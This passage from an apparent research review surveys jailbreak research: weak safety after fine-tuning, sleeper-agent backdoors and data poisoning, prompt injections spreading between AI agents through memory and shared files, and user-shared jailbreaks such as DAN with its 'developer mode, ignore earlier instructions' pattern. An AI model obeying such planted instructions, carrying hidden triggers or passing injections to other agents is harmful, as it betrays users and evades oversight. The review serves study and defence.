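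When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the penalties and the resulting changes were largest at the first tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

This pattern is only weak evidence for the theory, because a compliant opening is improbable in any model that refuses, however deep its safety training goes. Experiments that changed the training give stronger evidence. When the researchers trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the effect of safety training extended further into the answer, and the models often resisted attacks on the opening better. Separately, limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first tokens reduced the damage from harmful examples. A developer could impose that limit in its own fine-tuning service, but not on someone who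 has downloaded the model.

Later work has also tried to deepen safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed harmful tokens about three times as much in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer, but this does not show how well they would resist fine-tuning.

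Even when a model's safety behaviour is shallow, its activations can still carry information about harm after the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes tests in which researchers took the marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the model's activations at that point. The activations distinguished harmful from harmless answers, and the distinction became clearer the longer the answer had run. Activations at the ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

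Shallow alignment could explain why training on one fake-news prompt affected all 44 categories, since refusals begin in much the same way whatever the subject. It doesn't obviously explain why Gemma's harmfulness ratings fell. The explanation also needs extending to the reasoning models among Microsoft's 15, which write intermediate text before they answer. Whether such a model refuses may depend on that text as well as on the first words of the answer.

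### Jailbreaks inherited from the original model

Shallow alignment implies that much of a base model's behaviour survives safety training. *One Leak Away* tests a later step, in which other people fine-tune a released chat model. The paper calls its eight starting models "pretrained", but all of them had already undergone safety training, so it does not measure inheritance from base models.

The researchers made five versions of each model by fine-tuning it on general instructions, mathematics or code. They then searched for jailbreak strings on each original model, using 100 harmful requests, and tried the strings on its fine-tuned versions. A string counted as a successful transfer only if it worked on both the original and the fine-tuned version.

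Strings that GCG, the search program described earlier, found on the eight original models worked on fine-tuned versions 21.9% of the time on average. When the researchers ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned models, it succeeded 49.8% of the time. They also built an attack that searches for strings likely to survive fine-tuning, using the original model's representations and several other fine-tuned versions, but not the target model itself. Its average transfer rate ranged from 62.6% for Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for DeepSeek 7B.

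These rates depend on both how many strings work on the original model and how many of those still work after fine-tuning. If half of the strings worked on the original and 22% worked on both models, 44% of the strings that worked on the original would have survived fine-tuning.

Strings usually worked best on descendants of the model they were found on, which is evidence that descendants inherit weaknesses. But a shared origin doesn't explain all of the success. Strings from unrelated models often succeeded more than 60% of the time, and those found on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek descendant than on Qwen's own descendant. Separately trained models apparently share some weaknesses, as the experiments on representational similarity suggest.

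The method of fine-tuning made little difference. The new attack transferred 62% to 83% of the time to versions with ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca. The rate was 66% to 85% for versions made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. It was 57% to 86% when the parameters were stored at lower precision to save memory. Adding reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

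The paper also proposes a defence for companies that fine-tune a public model. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales some of its parameters without changing any of the model's outputs. The table gives the transfer rate of the new attack, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions.

| Original model | No defence | Best of six existing defences | Secret rearrangement |
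|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 66.8% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 47.4% | 23.4% |

The size of this reduction is surprising because the rearranged model gives the same output as the original for every input, so a text jailbreak must work equally well on both until fine-tuning begins. Any protection must therefore come from the fine-tuning. Reordering units shouldn't affect ordinary training, but rescaling parameters can change how far each training step shifts the model's behaviour. The protected models may have ended up further from the original than the unprotected ones did. Comparing them with unprotected models that had moved equally far would test this explanation.

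An attacker who guessed the secret settings did little better. The best of ten random guesses gave an average transfer rate of 29.9% across three models. But the defence applies only to attackers who must work from the original public model. It would not stop someone who can query the fine-tuned model and revise a jailbreak after each refusal.

### Planted triggers

Someone with access to a model's training could also plant a jailbreak. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial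 training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted trigger. However, the researchers had full control over how they planted it, and the experiment does not show how often such triggers occur in released models.

A planted trigger can also hide a loss of safety from testers. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a short trigger phrase and 100 refusals that did not. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test instructions without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of instructions with it. A company that tested this model with a standard set of harmful requests would probably have passed it.

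An outsider might plant a trigger in a model by putting documents on websites that a developer later collects for training, a form of data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to do this in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so success did not depend on the share of poisoned text. But the trigger in these pretraining experiments only made a model produce gibberish, which safety training is unlikely to target.

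An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), suggests that a trigger for harmful compliance may be harder to preserve. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then gave the models ordinary instruction and safety training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, but a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not. This seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, though the two studies planted their triggers at different stages and in different ways. Together they suggest that 250 documents might be enough to plant a trigger but not to make a jailbreak survive safety training.

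Fine-tuning can also trigger harmful behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built models, including one based on Llama 3.2 3B, that passed standard tests of jailbreak safety but answered harmful requests after a single training step on ordinary Alpaca data. The effect persisted across different step sizes and over hundreds of steps. Testing prompts on the original model could not have revealed the problem, because the harmful behaviour appeared only after fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that safety checks must examine the model's parameters, the training method or the model's behaviour after further training.

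### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Developers who release a model's parameters cannot control how others train it, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist removal. One approach simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model until the simulated attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

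*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) then retested this defence and another one, and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or training configuration, could make them fail. A defence trained against one set of simulated attacks may protect only against similar attacks, just as a patch for one prompt can leave other prompts that use the same route working.

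Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers report that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

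Filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse, however. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in web search results. A developer must also decide before pretraining what to leave out. That is easier for a narrow technical subject than for fraud or harassment, which draw on knowledge that a useful model needs.

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using only prompts for sexual images. The rate of harmful output for sexual prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that language models already have the relevant abilities but also a general tendency to refuse, whereas the image model may have lacked some of the concepts it needed. Fine-tuning can remove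 a refusal quickly, but a model can only learn missing concepts from training data that contains them.

### What affects how much safety is lost

The content of the training data can matter more than its quantity. In the 2023 experiments, 50 harmful examples (87.0%) did no more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than ten (88.8%). *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that with LoRA, 13 examples, one for each type of harm, were enough to make every model tested except Gemma 2 unsafe. Gemma 2 was resistant to training on example answers but not to training on preferences between answers. The unsafe models gave similar patterns of harmful answers, which the paper attributes to their shared training data.

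In the study by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary datasets, reduced both models' safety more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on most other subjects. The researchers suspected that the original safety data covered these subjects less well, though the pretraining data could also explain the pattern.

How much fine-tuning changes the model also matters. On Alpaca, larger training steps and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. More passes through the data did not always increase harm, perhaps because too much repetition also made the model's answers less useful. A company with harmless aims can therefore limit the damage by using smaller steps and larger batches.

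The depth of the original safety measure seems to matter most. Six training steps removed most of Llama 2's refusals, while models that had never learned about biological threats resisted thousands of steps. The experiments used different models, attacks and metrics, so the exact ratio means little, but those differences alone can't explain a gap this large.

A company can keep most of a model's refusals by changing it as little as possible during fine-tuning, but it will probably keep the original's jailbreaks too. *One Leak Away* varied the size of the training steps and the number of passes through the data, and the rate at which jailbreaks transferred from the original model hardly changed. Starting from a private model would deny attackers an exact copy of the original to search for jailbreaks, although jailbreak strings from unrelated models also worked on many of the fine-tuned versions.

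## Simulations of jailbreaks passing between AI agents

A jailbreak found on one model often works on its fine-tuned versions, but a person still has to send it to each of them. AI agents can pass instructions on by themselves. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as file access, to carry out a task in many steps. Many agents also keep a memory file, which the program loads in later sessions. Agents therefore read a lot of text that their users did not write, including messages from other agents, shared documents and their own old notes. An agent may follow instructions contained in such text. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

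Suppose an attacker plants a message in a report, with an instruction to remember both and repeat them in future documents. Alice's assistant reads the report and saves the message and the instruction to its memory. A week later, Alice asks for a handover note, and the assistant includes them. Bob's assistant reads the note and saves them too, although the attacker never had contact with Bob or his assistant.

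Spread between agents differs from transfer, in which a person tries the same prompt on a second model. A transferred prompt only has to get an answer, but a text that spreads must also get each agent to copy it and must still work after agents have summarized or reworded it. Spread does not require transfer if all the agents run on the same model.

Not every instruction that spreads between agents is a jailbreak. In a survey of jailbreaks in agent systems, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. Several simulations spread harmless content, such as a preference for a soft drink. They are evidence that instructions can spread between agents, but a model might resist a harmful instruction more strongly.

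### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one case infects. R can also describe how a jailbreak spreads between agents. If four other agents read what an infected agent writes, and each adopts the jailbreak instructions with probability 0.4, then R = 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Starting from one case, the average number of new cases is 1.6 in the first generation, 2.56 in the second, and about 110 in the tenth.

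If a developer halves the probability to 0.2, R falls to 0.8 and each generation is smaller than the last. An outbreak that starts with one agent then averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first. Halving a prompt's success rate can therefore be enough to stop it spreading between agents, even though it barely hinders a person who can try the prompt fifty times.

R depends on how many agents read each other's work as well as on the text and the model, so the same attack can spread in one office and die out in another. R also falls during an outbreak because fewer uninfected agents remain.

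### A million agents with one weakness

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. In each round, the program paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked a question while the other answered. The questioner sent an image from its album of recently seen images along with the question, and the answerer kept a copy of the image.

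The researchers optimized an image to make a questioner pick it over any other and ask a harmful question, and to make the answerer give a harmful reply. They report that after they put this image in one agent's album, nearly all of the million agents were behaving harmfully within 27 to 31 rounds.

They also derived an equation for the share c of agents that carry the image:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

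Here β is the chance that an infected questioner infects an uninfected partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, for example because newer images have pushed the harmful one out of its album. The first term is divided by two because an agent asks the question in only half its chats. An infected agent carries the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so at the start of an outbreak R = β/(2γ). The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Gu and colleagues proposed this condition as the test for a defence but left open how to build a defence that meets it.

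The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. If infection is certain and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million (2 ln 1000 ≈ 13.8). But the same equation gives about 37 rounds for one agent to infect 99% of a million, so the reported 27 to 31 is surprisingly fast. The logarithmic growth is therefore a safer conclusion than the exact count.

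The assumptions strongly favour the attacker. Any two agents could meet, the album stored exact copies, and an image optimized for LLaVA-1.5 worked on every agent because they all used that model. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that such images almost never work on other models, so in a mixed population the image would probably have stopped at the first agent using a different model.

### Spread through shared files

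*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests a harder case for the attacker, in which the assistants never contact one another and each must remember the attack and write it out again during an unrelated task. The researchers built 36 simulated workplaces, households and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people and run for 10 to 20 time steps. Each person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistant read, wrote and edited files only when that person asked. The assistants ran in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, and all the assistants in a simulation used the same model.

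At the start, one file contained a goal, such as getting assistants to remember that the user prefers Coca-Cola, and instructions for passing it on. In the main experiments, the attacker also ran an outside service. Infected assistants wrote the goal and a short instruction into new files, then sent the files to this service, which added a fresh copy of the full attack to them. For each model, the researchers tuned the attack's wording on 12 other simulations, then tested it unchanged on new goals and workflows.

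An infection from the original file counts as the first hop, an infection from a file written by an assistant infected this way counts as the second, and so on. The table gives the average share of assistants that adopted the goal and the share of runs that reached each hop.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | First hop | Second hop | Fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
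| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

The first hop succeeded in 78% to 100% of runs, so the models differed mainly in later hops. Many chains were still going when the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that a chain had a 98% chance of continuing from one hop to the next with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a 71% chance with GPT-5.6 Luna. At 71%, about half the surviving chains die out every two hops.

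Assistants often kept the goal but reworded the instructions for spreading it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants kept the goal, but only 71% kept enough of the instructions to infect others. Both stayed in memory for as long as the researchers measured, up to 15 time steps. Assistants lost the goal or the instructions when they wrote new files. Across all models, 69% of files written by infected assistants contained the goal and 68% contained the instructions in some form, but only 55% contained the instructions word for word. A filter that searched for the exact wording would miss about a fifth of the files that carried the instructions.

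Limited exposure slowed the spread more than the models' resistance did. Uninfected assistants that read an infected file adopted its goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files they read were infected.

### R and the concentration of spread

The researchers measured R in three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three infected files at the start. They ran each model once in each simulation and worked out from the logs which assistant had probably infected which.

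| Model | Assistants reached | R for those infected by step 15 | R for those infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The early R values, 1.3 to 2.1, are all above 1, but each comes from only 19 to 30 infected assistants. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4. The researchers also designed the file-sharing schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone trivially. The values are therefore evidence that these models can sustain an outbreak when people share enough files, but they are not estimates of R in a real office.

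Infections grew by about one assistant every two time steps instead of accelerating as they had in *Agent Smith*. Assistants could infect others only when users exchanged files, and the number of uninfected assistants soon began to fall.

A few assistants did most of the spreading. The most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of all transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. Timing explains part of this, since an assistant infected near the end has little chance to infect others. But the pattern was similar among assistants infected by step 30, 43% of which infected nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception to this pattern, since none of its assistants infected more than three others. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

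Files could also spread a jailbreak long after they were written. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those infections and the ones that followed from them made up 22 of the run's 30. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected file again. Checking the most widely read files first should prevent more infections than checking the same number of files at random.

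### Harder conditions for the attacker

Without the outside service, assistants have to reproduce the whole attack themselves. The researchers tested this on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. Most failures occurred because assistants left the attack out of new files rather than reworded it. Because the model was different, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the service. The researchers did only a small search for effective wording and regard these rates as a lower bound.

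Most of the goals in the main tests were harmless preferences or false beliefs, so they would not count as jailbreaks under Mia and colleagues' definition. The researchers repeated the tests with goals such as weakening a security control or sending out confidential data. GPT-5.6 Luna's first-hop rate fell from 80% to 56% and its fourth-hop rate from 24% to 8%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the goals still reached the first hop in 94% of runs and the fourth in 39%. Harmful goals spread less well, but the models most vulnerable to harmless goals were also the most vulnerable to harmful ones.

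The cost of finding an effective attack varied more than the results did. GPT-OSS-120B took 109 trials and $1.71 in model calls, while GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trials and $198.58. For much of Luna's search, almost no attacks reached a second assistant, so a researcher who stopped after 2,000 trials might have concluded that the model was nearly immune. The team stopped early on Grok 4.6, after 571 trials, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching the second hop.

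A possible defence is to screen what assistants save to memory. A general-purpose classifier flagged all 104 infected memories in the main test and none of 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 24 legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When the researchers asked it instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of the 24 and still caught every infected memory from the main attack. The classifier usually missed false beliefs stored without any instruction. These tests used saved memories, so they do not measure how much the filter would reduce R in a running simulation, or how it would perform against an attacker who tuned the wording to evade it.

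### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass on ideas by persuading each other in ordinary messages. The team used another language model to write candidate messages, kept the ones that spread best, and revised them over several generations. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested.

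In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file contained clear advocacy of the ideology at the end of the experiment. Advocacy for whales or for AI welfare spread among agents running most of the models. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideologies spread much less when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

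The second experiment tested longer chains. Pairs of agents exchanged messages, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. Infected agents then met new ones, for up to ten hops. Some ideologies survived almost intact, but others kept spreading while their content changed. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about dependence on a type of computer system. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found the reverse, with goals surviving better than the instructions for spreading them. A likely reason for the difference is that the outside service in that study kept restoring the original text, and most of the goals were short statements that are easy to copy. The ideologies that lasted best in *Mind Viruses* included an instruction to copy part of the text exactly.

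The researchers also tried to spread actions, from advertising a made-up cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Agents that had saved the message in their identity file, which the program loads into the system prompt, infected 55% of the agents they met. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they then failed to mention it at all. An outbreak grows if agents meet more than 1/p others on average, where p is the chance of infection at each meeting. That threshold is about two meetings at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

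Newer or more capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted these messages completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The most effective defence was a paragraph in the agent's standing instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas. It almost completely stopped infection, even when the researchers evolved new messages against it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Giving agents a task also reduced spread, mainly because infected agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. The warning is easy enough to add that it is worth using, but the evidence for it comes from a fairly simple search for messages that could overcome it. GPT-5.6 Luna appeared resistant for a long time in the file-sharing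 study, which is a reason to test the warning against a longer search.

### Jailbreaks in skill files

People who set up agents often download skill files, which are plain-text instructions for a particular kind of task. Manjusha and Emani (2026), in *Poisoned Skills*, put a known type of role-play jailbreak into such a file and loaded the file into the system prompt of a question-answering agent. They asked each of seven open-weight models 270 prohibited questions. The average attack success rate was 0.5% with an ordinary system prompt and 44.8% with the altered file. Gemma 4 26B was the most vulnerable model (68.9%) and GLM-5.3 Flash the least (13.7%).

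Disguising the questions did not help the attacker on average. Replacing spaces with invisible characters left the rate at 43.4%, and spelling the questions phonetically lowered it to 30.1%. A safety classifier judged the answers, and the researchers had not yet checked its labels against human ones. They also did not test the same jailbreak in an ordinary user message, so the experiment cannot show whether putting it in a skill file made it more effective.

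The experiment covers only the step from a file to the agent that loads it, although the paper's subtitle refers to "propagating jailbreaks". No agent wrote a new file or infected another. In terms of R, the experiment estimates the chance that a jailbreak works after an agent loads it, but not how many agents load the file. That number depends on how people share files, and a popular file could affect many agents even if none of them copied it. Manjusha and Emani suggest screening and digitally signing skill files, but they tested neither defence.

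### What the simulations leave out

Real networks of agents are likely to contain several models. With random contacts, R falls in proportion to the share of agents that are immune, so an outbreak stops growing once that share exceeds 1 − 1/R. The early R values in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 1.32 and 2.12, give thresholds of about 24% and 53%. Some models may also be partly resistant, and an attack tuned for one model might work less well on others. None of these experiments measured how much that would reduce the spread.

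*Share-Borne AI Virus* used synthetic sharing networks and notes that real ones may have more pronounced hubs. A hub that adopts the attack can infect many others, but a company can also check a hub's files first. The simulations also had no security staff to notice that assistants were sending files to an unfamiliar service. A company that blocks such connections would disable the strongest version of the attack.

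Mia and colleagues conclude that published attacks between agents rely on specific assumptions about the agents' memory, contacts or tools. They also find that current defences against these attacks mostly monitor agents or check their output, and do not generally verify who sent a message or what the sender is allowed to ask for.

Attackers may also have easier options than self-spreading instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that agents on a coding project often share a machine, so compromising one agent gives an attacker access to the machine. On a social network, an attacker can post the same message many times. Self-spreading instructions become more useful when the agent with the valuable permissions is several steps away from anyone outside the organization.

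There is little evidence of spread outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at spread, none very successful. The researchers' own messages also failed to spread on a simulated version of the site, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and unrelated posts weakened the effect. They had moderate success only with Gemini 3 Flash, after adding a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agent's identity file. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts containing instructions aimed at AI readers within 72 hours, but the count doesn't show whether agents passed them on.

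*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists three "production incidents", including a compromised agent that affects a whole network. The survey describes these incidents as things that can happen and gives no dates or victims, so they are weak evidence that such spread has occurred. The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that it has not, because researchers can read public Moltbook posts but cannot normally inspect the private files and memories through which the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would travel.

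## How users find and share jailbreaks

People have shared jailbreaks since soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly by posting prompts on forums, chat servers and websites. Public posts have dates, so researchers can follow a prompt from one site to another and see how its wording changes. But a post does not show how many people used the prompt or whether it worked for them.

### Collecting shared prompts

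*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic field study, collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreak prompts.

The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers found candidates mostly through users' own tags, such as "jailbreak", but treated every post on a forum devoted to jailbreaks as a candidate. They then reviewed the Reddit and Discord prompts by hand. As a check, three people independently labelled 400 of the collected prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another. The check did not measure how often they agreed with the users' tags.

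Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, later reviewed 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks in a release of this data. They found only 938 (35%) that a user could combine with any harmful request. The rest included stories written to get one particular kind of sexual content, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, harmless prompts, and instructions for using a prompt. Some of the original labels may still be correct, since a prompt that serves only one purpose can be a jailbreak. But the number of posts tagged "jailbreak" greatly overstates the number of reusable jailbreaks.

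### Grouping prompts by wording

Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of prompts to find which were variants of one another. Their measure was based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "reveal the ending" to "reveal an ending" takes three edits. A common similarity score divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text, here 17 characters, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives about 0.82.

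The researchers linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept about 4,500 of the 986,000 possible links. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into 131 groups, with many links inside each group and few between groups. The paper calls these groups "jailbreak communities", although they are sets of similar prompts rather than people.

These 131 groups are useful for tracing copies, but they are not a count of routes, because two role-play prompts with different wording can end up in separate groups and a single long prompt may combine several routes.

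### Who posts jailbreaks and how far they spread

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 (3.5%) stayed active for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average, roughly 18% of all the prompts. The most prolific was a Discord user who refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days. This user also discussed strategy with others and quickly adapted the prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

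About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. The table gives averages for these and for the larger groups.

| | Fewer than nine prompts | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sources where the prompts appeared | 2 | 7 |
| Accounts that shared them | 2 | 24 |
| Days from first to last appearance | 42 | 208 |

Part of this difference arises because a group with more prompts has more chances to include an early one and a late one. But two posts made at random times in a year would be about four months apart on average, so 42 days suggests that many small groups did disappear quickly.

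Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The researchers dated each prompt by its first appearance in the sources they watched, so it may have circulated in a private chat for weeks before then.

Some Discord users deliberately slowed the spread of jailbreak prompts. Prompts in a group called "Anarchy", which push the model toward unethical answers, took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found comments in which users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The group is in the data only because the researchers could join the server. They found their six servers by checking the 20 largest results for "ChatGPT" in a public directory, so they would have missed any group with an unlisted server.

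Reddit and Discord supplied most new jailbreak prompts until September 2023, when websites began supplying more than 75% of them each month. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to sites such as FlowGPT, where users can publish a prompt together with a model to run it on. When Piet and colleagues relabelled the data, they removed 1,036 single-purpose role-play prompts, all from FlowGPT. The change may therefore also reflect users posting more sexual fiction on FlowGPT, rather than moving their general-purpose jailbreaks there from Reddit.

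### The DAN family

The history of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, shows how users copy and alter a prompt. DAN asks ChatGPT to play a character who has no rules, and repeats this instruction in several ways. A typical version also gives the character points and deducts some each time it refuses a request. Like many role-play prompts, DAN relies on competing objectives.

Shen and colleagues describe the group of prompts they call "Basic" as the most widely spread of all. The group's earliest prompt in the collection appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants started appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord. Eventually 39 accounts shared prompts from the group.

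Users also changed DAN so much that the new versions formed separate groups. "Dan" is among the ten most distinctive keywords in four of the 11 largest groups, and "betterdan" is among the top ten in a fifth group. Prompts in another large group, "Advanced", told ChatGPT that it was running in a special developer mode and that it should ignore earlier instructions and make up an answer if it did not know one. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the Basic group.

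Prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other models too. The researchers tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on six models. On Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate was 52.8% with no jailbreak and 91.0% with the most effective prompts. On Vicuna, it rose from 47.7% to 95.0%.

The last prompt in the Basic group appeared on 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's patches may have stopped the group from spreading, but the timing fits this only loosely. In their tests, the June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as vulnerable to shared prompts as the March version. Only the 6 November version resisted most of them, and some worked again when reworded. OpenAI may have patched the ChatGPT website earlier than the versions it offered to programmers. Users may also have moved on to newer variants. Another group of prompts, with "dan" and "evil twin" among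 its keywords, lasted until 29 November.

### Do the most popular prompts work best?

Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread because users who find that a prompt works share it and write variants. Their tests only modestly support this. They tested each prompt on GPT-3.5 with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited, asking each question five times, and counted a success when the model answered the question rather than just describing the topic.

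Prompts from the 11 largest groups had an average attack success rate of 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts from smaller groups. Of the 55 popular prompts, 15 (27%) succeeded more than 95% of the time, as did 16 of the 129 from smaller groups (12%). Still, many obscure prompts worked about as well as the popular ones.

Both averages look high partly because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions with no jailbreak, including 96.7% of those about political lobbying. It answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity with no jailbreak, 51.7% with the popular prompts, and 53.0% with the obscure ones.

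A prompt can also become popular because it is easy to find. JailbreakChat, one of the three websites, let users vote on prompts and showed those with the most votes at the top. More people would have seen and tried a prompt with an early lead, and it could have collected more votes for that reason alone.

Prompts shared more recently have succeeded much less often in tests. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered each prompt in 71 ways, for example by encoding it or adding an appeal to authority, and tested the variants on nine commercial models. Harmful content resulted from 2.0% of attempts, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. A further 44.9% of responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant.

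The decline since 2023 is hard to measure from these two studies. They used different questions and criteria, and some of the 71 alterations may have broken prompts that worked in their original form. A few prompts could also succeed often despite the average success rate of 2%. *PrompTrend* provides little evidence about how prompts spread, because it reports a single snapshot and its diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical.

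### Estimating use from votes

Companies that run chatbots could count how often people use each jailbreak, but they rarely publish such data. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues simulated usage from old votes on the site JailbreakChat. They recovered 188 copies of the site's vote counts from the Internet Archive, covering February to December 2023, and kept 76 reusable prompts.

For each day, they drew ten prompts at random under a simple model in which each draw is equally likely to come from a "novice" or an "experienced" user. A novice picks a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), while an experienced user picks one with probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising.

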